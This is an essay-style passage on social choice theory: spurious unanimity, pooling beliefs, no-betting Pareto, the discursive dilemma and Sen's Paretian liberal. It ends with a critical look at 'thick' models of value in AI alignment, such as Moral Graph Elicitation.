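Mongin imagines a poor country with old traditions of craft and farming. A river separates it from a neighbour that has grown rich quickly, at the expense of its own traditions and environment. An international organisation will fund a bridge if the people of the poor country want one, and they all do. Some of them expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and people, which will end a way of life they think backward. The others love that way of life and think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses, so they expect the bridge only to make life a little more convenient.

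At least one group is wrong about what will happen, and will regret the bridge if it finds out. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, and thinks it gives the organisation no case for paying. His argument has three premises:

1. An observer who ranks one option above another needs a reason for doing so.
2. The mere fact that people prefer an option is not such a reason.
3. The observer may use only people's preferences and their reasons for them, without adding values of his own.

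The observer's reasons must therefore come from people's own reasons. If those conflict, he needs a further principle to choose between them, and the third premise doesn't let him supply one. So the agreement doesn't bind him, but the conflict doesn't show that the bridge is a bad idea either, which leaves him without an answer.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Mongin defends it by pointing out that a person's preference for reading over exercise doesn't show that she should read more, or that the state should spend more on libraries. A smoker may prefer to go on smoking even if stopping would be better for him. But anyone who thinks people have authority over their own lives will say that their wishes are a reason in themselves. Mongin partly allows for this by accepting that a unanimous decision by citizens may be legitimate because it is theirs. (The convergence view, on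 which citizens may accept a law for different reasons, is also about legitimacy.) He is arguing against economists and officials who conclude from people's agreement that the outcome is better, and the premise is plausible as an objection to that conclusion.

### How two disagreements can cancel out

This example shows how misleading agreement can be. Ann and Bob own shops at opposite ends of a village and are considering a joint project. The outcome depends on whether a new road passes Ann's shop (event S). If it does, the project helps Ann a little and hurts Bob a lot. If it doesn't, their positions are reversed.

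| | Ann | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of S | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of the project if S happens | +1 | −5 | −2 |
| Value of the project otherwise | −5 | +1 | −2 |
| Expected value | +0.4 | +0.4 | −2 |

Ann expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4, and Bob expects 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4, so both say yes. But a council that averages their beliefs and their utilities gets −2, and would get −2 whatever probability it gave to S, because Ann's and Bob's utilities add up to −4 with or without the road. So a council that counts their gains and losses equally can tell that the project is bad for them as a pair without knowing who is right about the road.

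*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six. They can't both be right. If they had similar beliefs about who would win, they wouldn't fight.

Such cases are not rare in theory. Mongin shows that, under the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree for opposite reasons.

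### Why the council would have to ignore someone

Suppose the council wants to keep both the Pareto principle and Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities when Ann and Bob disagree about the odds. It weights Ann's utility by *a* and Bob's by *b*, and assigns its own probability *q* to S.

Now someone offers Ann a bet that gives her +1 if S happens and −9 otherwise, and doesn't affect Bob. With her probability of 0.9, Ann is indifferent, and so is Bob. The council must therefore be indifferent too, which means that

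*a* × [*q* − 9(1 − *q*)] = 0.

Either *a* is 0 or *q* is 0.9. By the same reasoning, a bet that gives Bob +1 if S doesn't happen and −9 if it does shows that either *b* is 0 or *q* is 0.1. Since *q* can't be both 0.9 and 0.1, *a* or *b* must be 0, so the council has to give one person no weight.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser published an impossibility result of this kind in 1979, and Mongin proved another in 1995. A council that combines its members' beliefs and values into one set of each can't also respect every unanimous preference, unless it lets one person dictate or the members already share their beliefs. Most researchers respond by giving up the full Pareto principle, because they think a council should have consistent beliefs. Mongin's argument about reasons leads to the same conclusion without requiring the council to assign probabilities.

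### Agreeing on the odds first

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose keeping the principle only for choices whose results depend on events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. For example, Ann and Bob may agree that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If they are both indifferent between two deals that depend on the coin, the council should be indifferent too. But it can ignore their agreement about the project, because they disagree about the road.

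The council meets this modest condition if and only if its utilities are a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The first step of the proof shows why the condition constrains the council's beliefs. If everybody gives an event a probability of ½, nobody minds whether a prize is awarded when the event happens or when it doesn't. The council can't mind either, so it must also give the event a probability of ½.

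Gilboa and colleagues also had a political reason for wanting a positive result. They feared that if no rule could represent everyone, a president elected by a narrow majority might feel excused from trying to do so.

Averaging beliefs has a weakness, though, which Mongin illustrates with an urn. Say that one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and the question is whether they have drawn an odd number of white balls in total. Both have drawn a white one. Each thinks the other probably didn't, so each gives "odd" a probability of 90%, and the average is also 90%. Under the restricted principle, the council would follow them if they both wanted to bet on "odd". But anyone who hears both answers can work out that both drew a white ball, which makes the total two. The pair are certain to lose even though they share a belief and a goal. They would have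 changed their minds if each had heard the other's answer before betting.

In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (2019), Mongin and Pivato raise a related objection to averaging, which they call complementary ignorance. In one of their solutions, the council follows people on the events they agree about and forms its own probabilities for everything else. This avoids both problems but leaves open where the council should get those probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle already knows enough to pool their private information. If so, the planner should pool it before applying the principle.

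### Telling a bet from a shared risk

Requiring people to agree on the odds would also exclude many sensible deals. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) gives the example of Agnes, who has an idea for a company that would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose $1 million if it failed. She puts the chance of success at 90% but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry puts it at only 30%, but he can afford the risk, and he provides the $1 million in return for half the profit. Agnes has nothing to lose, and Barry gains on average if the chance of success is above one in six, so the deal would still benefit both of them if they agreed on any chance above that.

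Two people bet a dollar against each other on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. One thinks the probability is two thirds and the other thinks it is one third. Both therefore expect to gain, but no single probability would make both of them right to expect a gain.

The proposed test for telling these cases apart has two parts. Everyone affected must prefer the change given their own beliefs, and there must be a single probability at which they would all prefer it. Agnes and Barry pass, but Ann and Bob fail the second part because the project is good for Ann only if the probability of S is above five sixths, and good for Bob only if it is below one sixth. A change provably fails the second part exactly when people's gains and losses can be weighted so that their total is not positive in any possible outcome, as happens with equal weights for Ann and Bob.

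The second part of the test is practical to apply because it requires knowing what each outcome is worth to people, but not how likely they think it is. Gilboa and colleagues have in mind pension funds that must publish their trades and might have to justify them to a regulator. The test is also cautious about rejecting changes, because the shared probability may be one that nobody holds. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong would accept only probabilities that lie among people's actual beliefs or between them. Gilboa and colleagues reply that if each person may be wrong, they may all be wrong. That is true, but a change can then pass because of a belief that everyone involved would reject.

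### People who are unsure of the odds

Few people can assign exact probabilities to the effects of a new road. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the test may be too narrow for people who are unsure of the odds. In 2016 Eric Danan and colleagues studied people who consider a range of probabilities plausible and prefer an option only if it is better throughout that range. A council serving such people can follow the Pareto principle and still give everyone some weight, provided that at least one probability lies in everyone's range.

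*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) shows that overlapping ranges of probabilities are not enough to respect everyone's preferences when people consider some probabilities more plausible than others. Everyone must share a *most* plausible probability. If Ann's is 0.60 and Bob's is 0.61, the council has to ignore one of them, however similar their views are otherwise.

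Sharing a range doesn't prevent spurious agreement either. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, imagine two politicians who both think the probability of some event could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A reform would give the first politician 30 if the event happened and −70 if it didn't, and the second the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. The first won't say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because at a probability of 0.8 she would expect to gain

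0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10

from the reform. The second won't say so either, because he would expect the same gain at 0.2. If the council had to share every doubt that they both have, it couldn't endorse the status quo, although the reform is worth −20 on average whatever happens. Kurata and Nakamura would therefore have the council follow shared doubts only when people agree about how good the outcomes are.

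People can also hold conflicting beliefs about one another. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) describes a group in which some members favour an amendment, others oppose it, and each side believes that more than two thirds of the group agree with it. Everyone supports deciding by a two-thirds vote because both sides expect to win.

Nakada and colleagues suggest a test for voting rules that doesn't rely on any one person's forecast. Whatever the pattern of opinion, at least one person should get their way more than half the time. If no one did, everyone would do at least as well under a rule that always gave the opposite result. Suppose nine people use the two-thirds rule, and exactly five of them, chosen at random each time, favour each proposal. Every proposal is rejected and each person gets their way only four times in nine, so the rule fails the test. If any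 pattern of opinion is possible, the only rules that pass are majority votes, weighted or unweighted, that can never end in a tie.

### Three judges and two questions

Asking people for their reasons and combining those might help the council avoid these problems, but the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager discovered a difficulty with this in 1986. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. Under the law, he does if and only if he had a duty to take care and was negligent.

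| | Duty? | Negligent? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | yes | yes | yes |
| Second judge | yes | no | no |
| Third judge | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The defendant pays if the judges vote on the two premises and apply the law, but not if they vote directly on the conclusion. Each judge is consistent, yet a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

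List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose a group must judge two separate claims and also whether both are true. No procedure can always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgments if it also meets three conditions:

- it works for every consistent set of judgments that the members might hold;
- it treats all members alike;
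- it treats all claims alike, so that the same pattern of votes always leads to the same verdict.

The table shows why for three judges. Two accept that there was a duty, two that there was negligence, and two that no damages are due. The procedure must give all three claims the same verdict. If it accepts them all, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, the group holds that damages are due even though there was no duty and no negligence.

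The theorem resembles Arrow's, and one way to avoid its conclusion resembles the restriction to single-peaked preferences. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) drops the first condition. Some groups, though not the three judges, can be lined up so that, on every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. If such a group has an odd number of members, the majority agrees with the person in the middle on every claim, so its judgments are as consistent as that person's.

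### Voting on reasons or on results

The other solution is to give some claims priority over others. A court can vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, or vote on the conclusion without voting on the premises. Voting on the premises gives the losing party an explanation and later courts a precedent, but it also gives judges a reason to vote strategically. The second judge, who thinks no damages are due, could get that result by voting that there was no duty, even though he believes there was one. Voting on the conclusion removes that incentive, but the court may be unable to state any grounds that a majority accepts.

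Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of being right about each premise, independently of the others.

| What is true | Correct result from voting on premises | Correct result from voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 61% | 49% |
| Only one premise | 83% | 89% |
| Neither premise | 95% | 98% |

A judge who votes for damages must accept both premises, so damages are harder to win when judges vote on the conclusion than when they vote on each premise. That protects innocent defendants but makes people with good claims more likely to lose. If judges have to explain their decisions, voting on the premises seems better, since a court that can't say whether there was a duty gives little guidance to anyone else.

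But voting on premises can even overrule a unanimous court. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, adds a third requirement, that the negligence caused the damage, and supposes that each of the three judges rejects a different requirement. Every judge therefore thinks no damages are due, but the court accepts each premise by two votes to one, so the defendant has to pay.

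In this case the court could avoid the problem by accepting a premise only if more than two thirds of the judges support it. That solution doesn't work for more complicated decisions, such as whether to approve a project that must meet at least two of four criteria. Nehring proves that every method of deciding the criteria one by one, except letting a single person decide them all, will sometimes overrule a result that everyone agrees on.

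### When differences do no harm

Institutions can rely on some agreements without examining people's reasons. Most trade depends on people wanting different things, so requiring them to have the same tastes would remove their reason to trade. In an example from the no-betting paper, two people swap an apple for a banana because their tastes differ, and neither will turn out to have been wrong.

Mongin thinks that even differences in values can make agreement spurious. In another version of his bridge story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. The people he calls cynics want the traditional way of life to end but dislike the convenience for the poor, and the sentimentalists feel the opposite way. Suppose each group values what it wants at +3 and what it dislikes at −1. The bridge is then worth +2 to both groups,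 so the average is also +2. Adding up utilities reversed Ann and Bob's unanimous preference, but it can't do that when people agree about what will happen. Nobody will be disappointed by this bridge, so this seems the weakest part of Mongin's case.

Values and beliefs can be mixed, though, as they were in Owen's figure for the footbridge. Mongin's cynics dislike convenience for the poor because they expect the poor to demand more political power once they are better off, and they may be mistaken about this. An institution that assumes differences of taste are harmless should check that they aren't partly differences of belief.

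### Whose interests are at stake?

Nehring argues that how much a unanimous preference should count depends on whom the decision is for. Two partners are considering an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One partner puts the first event at 90% and the second at 10%, and the other does the reverse. Both therefore see a 9% chance of success, just below the 10% they need to break even, so both want to decline. But if they average their estimates, each event has a 50% chance. The chance of success is then 25%, and the investment looks excellent.

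If the money is their own, Nehring thinks they should decline, for two reasons. Reasonable people may hold different beliefs, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either has made a mistake. Even if one has, people are entitled to make mistakes with their own money. He calls this a case of shared self-interest.

Now suppose the partners are trustees investing for a child, a case Nehring calls shared responsibility. Their own wishes no longer count, and they owe the child the best use of what they know. He argues that if all their evidence concerns the two events separately, they may rightly combine it event by event and invest. He admits that this is close to a paradox, since either trustee acting alone should decline.

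Nehring is right that the trustees' agreement doesn't settle the matter, but overruling it requires confidence in the method of averaging. If they multiply their two estimates for each event and take the square root, a method he also considers, they get 30% for each event and 9% for both, and should decline after all. A court or board about to overrule all its members would do better to talk further first.

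Unlike the partners, Ann and Bob each expect to gain at the other's expense. If nobody else is affected, the village can let them go ahead for the same reason that it lets friends bet on a football match, and nobody has to think it a good idea. The objection matters much more if they ask the council to pay for the project, or if the council treats their two votes as evidence that the project is worth having. The council would then be spending other people's money based on two forecasts that can't both be right. Mongin's international organisation is in that position too, and its bridge would also affect a generation that has no say.

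The council may need much less than a full account of people's reasons to detect the problem. If Ann and Bob each write down what the project would be worth to them with the road and without it, the council can see that no single forecast about the road would make the project worthwhile for both. It doesn't need to know why they care or how likely they think the road is.

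## Should every preference count, whatever lies behind it?

Suppose three more villagers each tell the council that the footbridge would leave them 10 better off. Nell has never been able to get to the clinic or the evening classes on the far bank, and she stopped wanting to years ago, so she reports a gain of only 10. Tom would never cross the bridge, but he dislikes Owen and enjoys the thought of people walking past Owen's window all night. Vera wants to reach a betting shop on the far bank, but most mornings she wishes she didn't want to go there.

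If everyone else's gains and losses add up to −25, these three reports bring the total to +5, and the council builds. Without Tom's report the total falls to −5, and without Vera's as well it falls to −15. If the council also decides that Nell's real gain is 40, the total rises to +15. Each correction may seem reasonable, but the council can't tell from three identical reports which to correct.

### People who have learned to want less

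The philosopher Jon Elster compared people like Nell to the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People with adaptive preferences have stopped wanting what they can't get, through a process they don't notice or control. Elster distinguished this from deliberately changing what one wants, as when someone who can no longer run takes up chess. He asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just society if those wants depend on what people could get.

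Sen, who shares this worry, cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. A health service that assigned doctors according to complaints would have sent nearly all of them to the widowers.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum met severely malnourished women in southern India who had not thought of themselves as malnourished until a government programme taught them about nutrition. She argues that governments should guarantee every citizen a basic level of certain opportunities, such as health care and education, whether or not people ask for them. The village would then give Nell a way to reach the clinic because everyone should have one, without having to work out what she would have wanted if her life had gone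 differently.

Somebody still has to decide which opportunities belong on the list. Nell may also be content at home, with nothing wrong with her preferences. But if the council is mistaken about her, it has only paid for a bridge she doesn't use. Making her attend the evening classes would do her more harm.

### Preferences about other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what a person gets, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) recounts Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may favour the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences. He argued that counting external ones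 would amount to "double counting" and would make people's chances of getting what they want depend on how much others like them.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out part of what someone wants is undercounting. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is supposed to prove, since Tom has handed in one report, like everyone else.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case that gives a better argument for excluding some of these preferences. He imagined a majority so prejudiced that just knowing about a small minority upsets them. If each member of the majority would gain 1 unit of utility from driving out a family that would lose 5,000, driving the family out increases total utility once the majority exceeds 5,000 people. The utilitarian R. M. Hare answered that nobody's prejudice is intense enough for such cases to arise in practice.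 But as Chang points out, mild prejudice is enough if many people share it. Giving prejudice a tenth of its normal weight would only raise the number needed to 50,000, so Chang would give it no weight.

Harsanyi also wanted to exclude sadism, envy and malice. He thought utilitarian duties come from goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards Tom gives nobody a reason to help him hurt Owen. Tom still belongs to the moral community, but his spiteful preferences should not count. Harsanyi's argument is more convincing than Dworkin's because it openly relies on a moral judgement rather than on arithmetic.

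Kind preferences are harder to deal with. Harsanyi at first counted people's concern for family and friends, but later agreed with Dworkin that it should be left out. Much of the 70 that Marta would pay for the bridge reflects concern for her sick parent. If the parent also reported a gain of 30 from her visits, adding the two figures could count the same benefit twice. Ng, in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, would count the happiness Marta gets from seeing her parent happy and exclude any concern beyond that. This makes sense in principle, but Marta could hardly divide her 70 that way, and no official could check the result.

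Dworkin went further and excluded even personal preferences that depend on moral or political views, such as a wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner would then have to ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would have a reason to make them recycle less. He would let people's convictions count when they concern their own lives and exclude them only when they concern how others should live. Under this rule, Owen's wish for quiet would count equally whether he is a light sleeper or prays at night.

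### Impulses that people would disown

Vera's wish to bet is about her own life, but she might prefer the council to ignore it. Harsanyi distinguished "manifest" preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a calm state of mind. He thought only true preferences should count towards social welfare. This approach still uses Vera's own standards, but nobody can observe what she would want under those conditions, and her friends may disagree about it.

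Some economists set aside choices that people make under the influence of addiction or similar conditions. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, reply that preferences alone can't show which conditions should disqualify a choice. To decide this, an economist needs some prior view of what is good for people.

People can sometimes decide for themselves which of their preferences should count. Many casinos let gamblers sign up to be turned away. If the betting shop did the same, Vera could sign up in the morning and the staff would refuse her bets in the evening. The rules would put her earlier instruction first, so the staff wouldn't need to know why she gambles or why she wants to stop. This is better than having the council guess her true preference, but it works only for people who recognise that they have a problem.

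### Two readers and one book

Respecting what people want for themselves can conflict with the Pareto principle, under which society must follow any unanimous preference. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, started from the common complaint that majority rule can override personal choices. If you want pink walls in your own house, society should let you have them, even if most people would like them white. Sen showed that a personal right as small as this can also conflict with a unanimous preference.

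His example has two people, a prude and a lewd man, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would rather not read it, but he would suffer through it to stop the lewd man from enjoying it. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would enjoy the prude's embarrassment even more.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | the prude reads it | the lewd man reads it |
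| Lewd man | the prude reads it | the lewd man reads it | nobody reads it |

Suppose each of them may decide whether to read the book himself when the other isn't reading it. Society must then rank the options as follows:

- The lewd man reading is better than nobody reading, because that is his decision and he wants to read.
- Nobody reading is better than the prude reading, because that is the prude's decision and he doesn't want to.
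- The prude reading is better than the lewd man reading, because both of them prefer it.

These three rankings form a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can work for every possible set of preferences, respect the Pareto principle, give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each, and always avoid cycles. Sen's theorem, unlike Arrow's, doesn't require independence of irrelevant alternatives, so letting the two men report how strongly they feel wouldn't remove the conflict. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, finds a version of the same problem for republican freedom, which means not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power.

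Sen concluded that society shouldn't always follow a unanimous preference. Mongin reached a similar conclusion about agreements that depend on conflicting beliefs. The two readers in Sen's example, however, agree about all the facts. Their agreement is suspect because each is mainly interested in what the other reads.

### Filtering, fixed rights and trades

One remedy is to filter preferences before combining them. Goodin (1995) argues in *Laundering preferences* that philosophers turn too quickly to rights when some preferences seem "dirty". They should first try to clean up the preferences by looking at what lies behind people's rankings. If the council counts only what each man wants to read himself, the lewd man gets the book and there is no cycle.

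In this case the council can apply the filter without asking for anyone's reasons. The only difference between the lewd man reading and nobody reading is what the lewd man does, so the prude's preference between these outcomes must be about somebody else. But a footbridge affects many people. Tom's 10 could come from spite or from a love of evening walks. The council would have to ask him which, and he would soon learn to say he loves walking even if his motive was spite.

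The philosopher Robert Nozick held that individuals first fix some features of the world by using their rights, and society then chooses only among the options that remain. If both readers use their rights, the lewd man reads the book and society has nothing left to decide.

Dworkin defended certain rights as a substitute for a filter. An election can't separate voters' personal preferences from their external ones, so the law should protect in advance the freedoms that external preferences are most likely to threaten, such as free speech and sexual freedom. The great advantage is that nobody has to examine voters' motives. However, these rights apply regardless of motive. A right to quiet at night would protect Owen from Tom's malice, but it would also let Owen stop Marta from reaching her parent.

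Mill's version requires a judgement about people's interests. According to *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (Green, 2019), Mill would let any group do what its members all want, as long as they don't damage the interests of anyone outside it. Disliking what the group does doesn't count as damage, so the lewd man may read the book.

Green proves that, under certain conditions, Mill's principle supports exactly the same changes as the Pareto principle. The main conditions are that people's preferences depend only on their own and others' interests, and that nobody objects to a change that doesn't harm his own interests if everyone else is happy with it. The prude breaks the second condition if reading affects only the reader's interests. The two principles are therefore most likely to conflict when people object to choices that don't harm their own interests.

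Allan Gibbard suggested letting people waive their rights. The prude could promise to read the book if the lewd man promised not to, and both would prefer the outcome. Sen objected that this always sacrifices personal rights to people's wishes about one another. Chang replies that it does so only when the people who hold the rights care more about those wishes than about their rights, and that a liberal should respect their priorities.

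Sen also pointed out that the lewd man couldn't make sure that the prude read the book. Chang treats this as a practical difficulty that doesn't make the trade any less desirable. But it matters for an institution that has to enforce the deal, since somebody would have to watch the prude read. Sen added that people who believe in minding their own business may not want such a trade at all, even if it would make them happier. Chang answers that in that case they don't prefer its result, all things considered, so there is no unanimous preference to violate. Sen later agreed that people should generally be free to exchange rights of this kind, so the dispute is narrower than it looks.

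Trading relies entirely on people's existing preferences, so it offers no protection against adaptive ones. Nell might sell her right to use the clinic for almost nothing. Laws against selling oneself into slavery reflect a similar doubt about whether consent is always enough.

Chang combines two of these approaches. He would exclude external preferences when people's wishes conflict, but count them when everyone favours the same change. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell find it odd that a trivial difference could then change the basis of a decision. Suppose a plan satisfies Tom's spite, leaves Owen a penny better off and affects nobody else. Both men want it, so a council following Chang's rule approves it. If the plan costs Owen a penny instead, Tom's spite no longer counts and the council rejects it.

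Chang replies that the two cases differ in kind, because only the second requires Owen to give something up to satisfy Tom. That seems morally right. But in practice Owen could block the plan by understating his gain by two pennies, so the council would need very reliable figures.

| Remedy | Who reads the book | What the institution must find out |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out external preferences | the lewd man | which preferences are about other people, often by asking for reasons |
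| Fix rights in advance | the lewd man | nothing about these two people, once somebody has chosen the rights |
| Let people trade their rights | the prude, if both keep their promises | whether both freely agreed |
| Chang's combination | the prude | whether everyone agrees and, if not, which preferences are about other people |

### Thick models of value

Some AI researchers want institutions to learn much more about people's reasons. Edelman and colleagues argue that markets, governments and AI systems lose information about what people care about as it passes between them. A person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement" to a social media platform's software, then a count of daily users to the company, then quarterly revenue to investors. Someone who scrolls compulsively looks the same in the data as someone enjoying a friend's holiday photos.

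*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues similarly that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a utility number leaves out. It also cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that, even if we favour simple explanations, a person's behaviour alone can't rule out that he is consistently choosing what he wants least. We dismiss that possibility because of what we already believe about people. So Vera's visits to the betting shop don't by themselves show whether she is glad to be there.

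AI companies also write down values in ordinary language, for example by instructing a chatbot to be helpful. Edelman and colleagues think this leaves too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a helpful chatbot might provide them, refuse, or only explain the ideas. The word "helpful" doesn't specify how to weigh helping the student pass against helping them learn.

Their alternative is a "thick" model of value, a structured description of what people value, why, and how their values fit together. They compare it to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. One such model might include only what people value as part of living well, and exclude means such as acquiring wealth. Another might record when a new value improves on older ones. Someone torn between honesty and tact, for instance, might decide that respect for the other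 person explains when each should come first.

The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. One of their test questions was how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed people about what they would pay attention to when giving this advice. Some who began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up naming considerations such as whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The method combined these judgements into a network to find the values the group considered wisest.

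In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their value didn't win. That is encouraging for such a divisive subject, but it doesn't show that the advice would be better or that the interviews captured people's views accurately. A participant who thinks abortion is wrong might reasonably complain that a recommendation to consult mentors leaves out the main point. In their comparison of approaches, Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical" and note that few working examples exist.

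Their larger proposals go well beyond this evidence. In one, an AI intermediary would bargain for thousands of consumers and pay companies according to how much they improved the consumers' lives by the consumers' own standards. A gym would earn money when its members stayed fit and lively, not when they renewed their subscriptions. In another, AI representatives with models of citizens' values would negotiate over a company's building plans when human regulators were too slow to respond.

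Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion from similar criticisms. They think an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Different systems could follow different standards. This approach requires much less knowledge of each individual, much as a doctor can follow a professional code without knowing everything each patient values.

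### Who controls the filter?

An obvious objection to thick models is that they are paternalistic. Edelman and colleagues want AI assistants to help people recognise their own lasting values. If someone asks for help with "healthy living", the assistant might check whether she wants to enjoy physical activity or improve her blood test results. This is just good advice as long as she can ignore it. It becomes paternalism if the assistant, or an institution using the same model, acts on its own view of her values after she has rejected it. Edelman and colleagues list distinguishing real moral help from subtle manipulation as an open problem.

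The people who design the model also have a great deal of power. A rule that leaves out acquiring wealth as a mere means may exclude most of what a poor family cares about this year, though it sounds harmless to someone with savings. An interviewer that treats some answers as slogans and others as real values can change the result before anyone votes. Edelman and colleagues reply that every method has this problem, because somebody always has to choose which of countless possible comparisons to ask about. They are right, but it is much easier to notice and complain about an option missing from a ballot paper than to notice that a computer has put one's religious conviction in the wrong category.

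Thick models also require people to give up privacy. Vera would have to reveal her gambling, and Tom would have to reveal his spite or lie about it. An intermediary that paid a dating service according to how its customers' relationships turned out would need to follow those relationships for years. Encryption like that in the Danish beet auction could limit who sees such records, but somebody would first have to create them.

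Finally, the model may be wrong about everyone at once, and the damage then depends on whether people can opt out. Edelman and colleagues also suggest using thick models to identify harmful economic activity, such as selling addictive products, and taxing it more heavily. If a model wrongly classified online chess as addictive, players could leave an intermediary that refused to pay for it, but they couldn't opt out of a higher tax on it.
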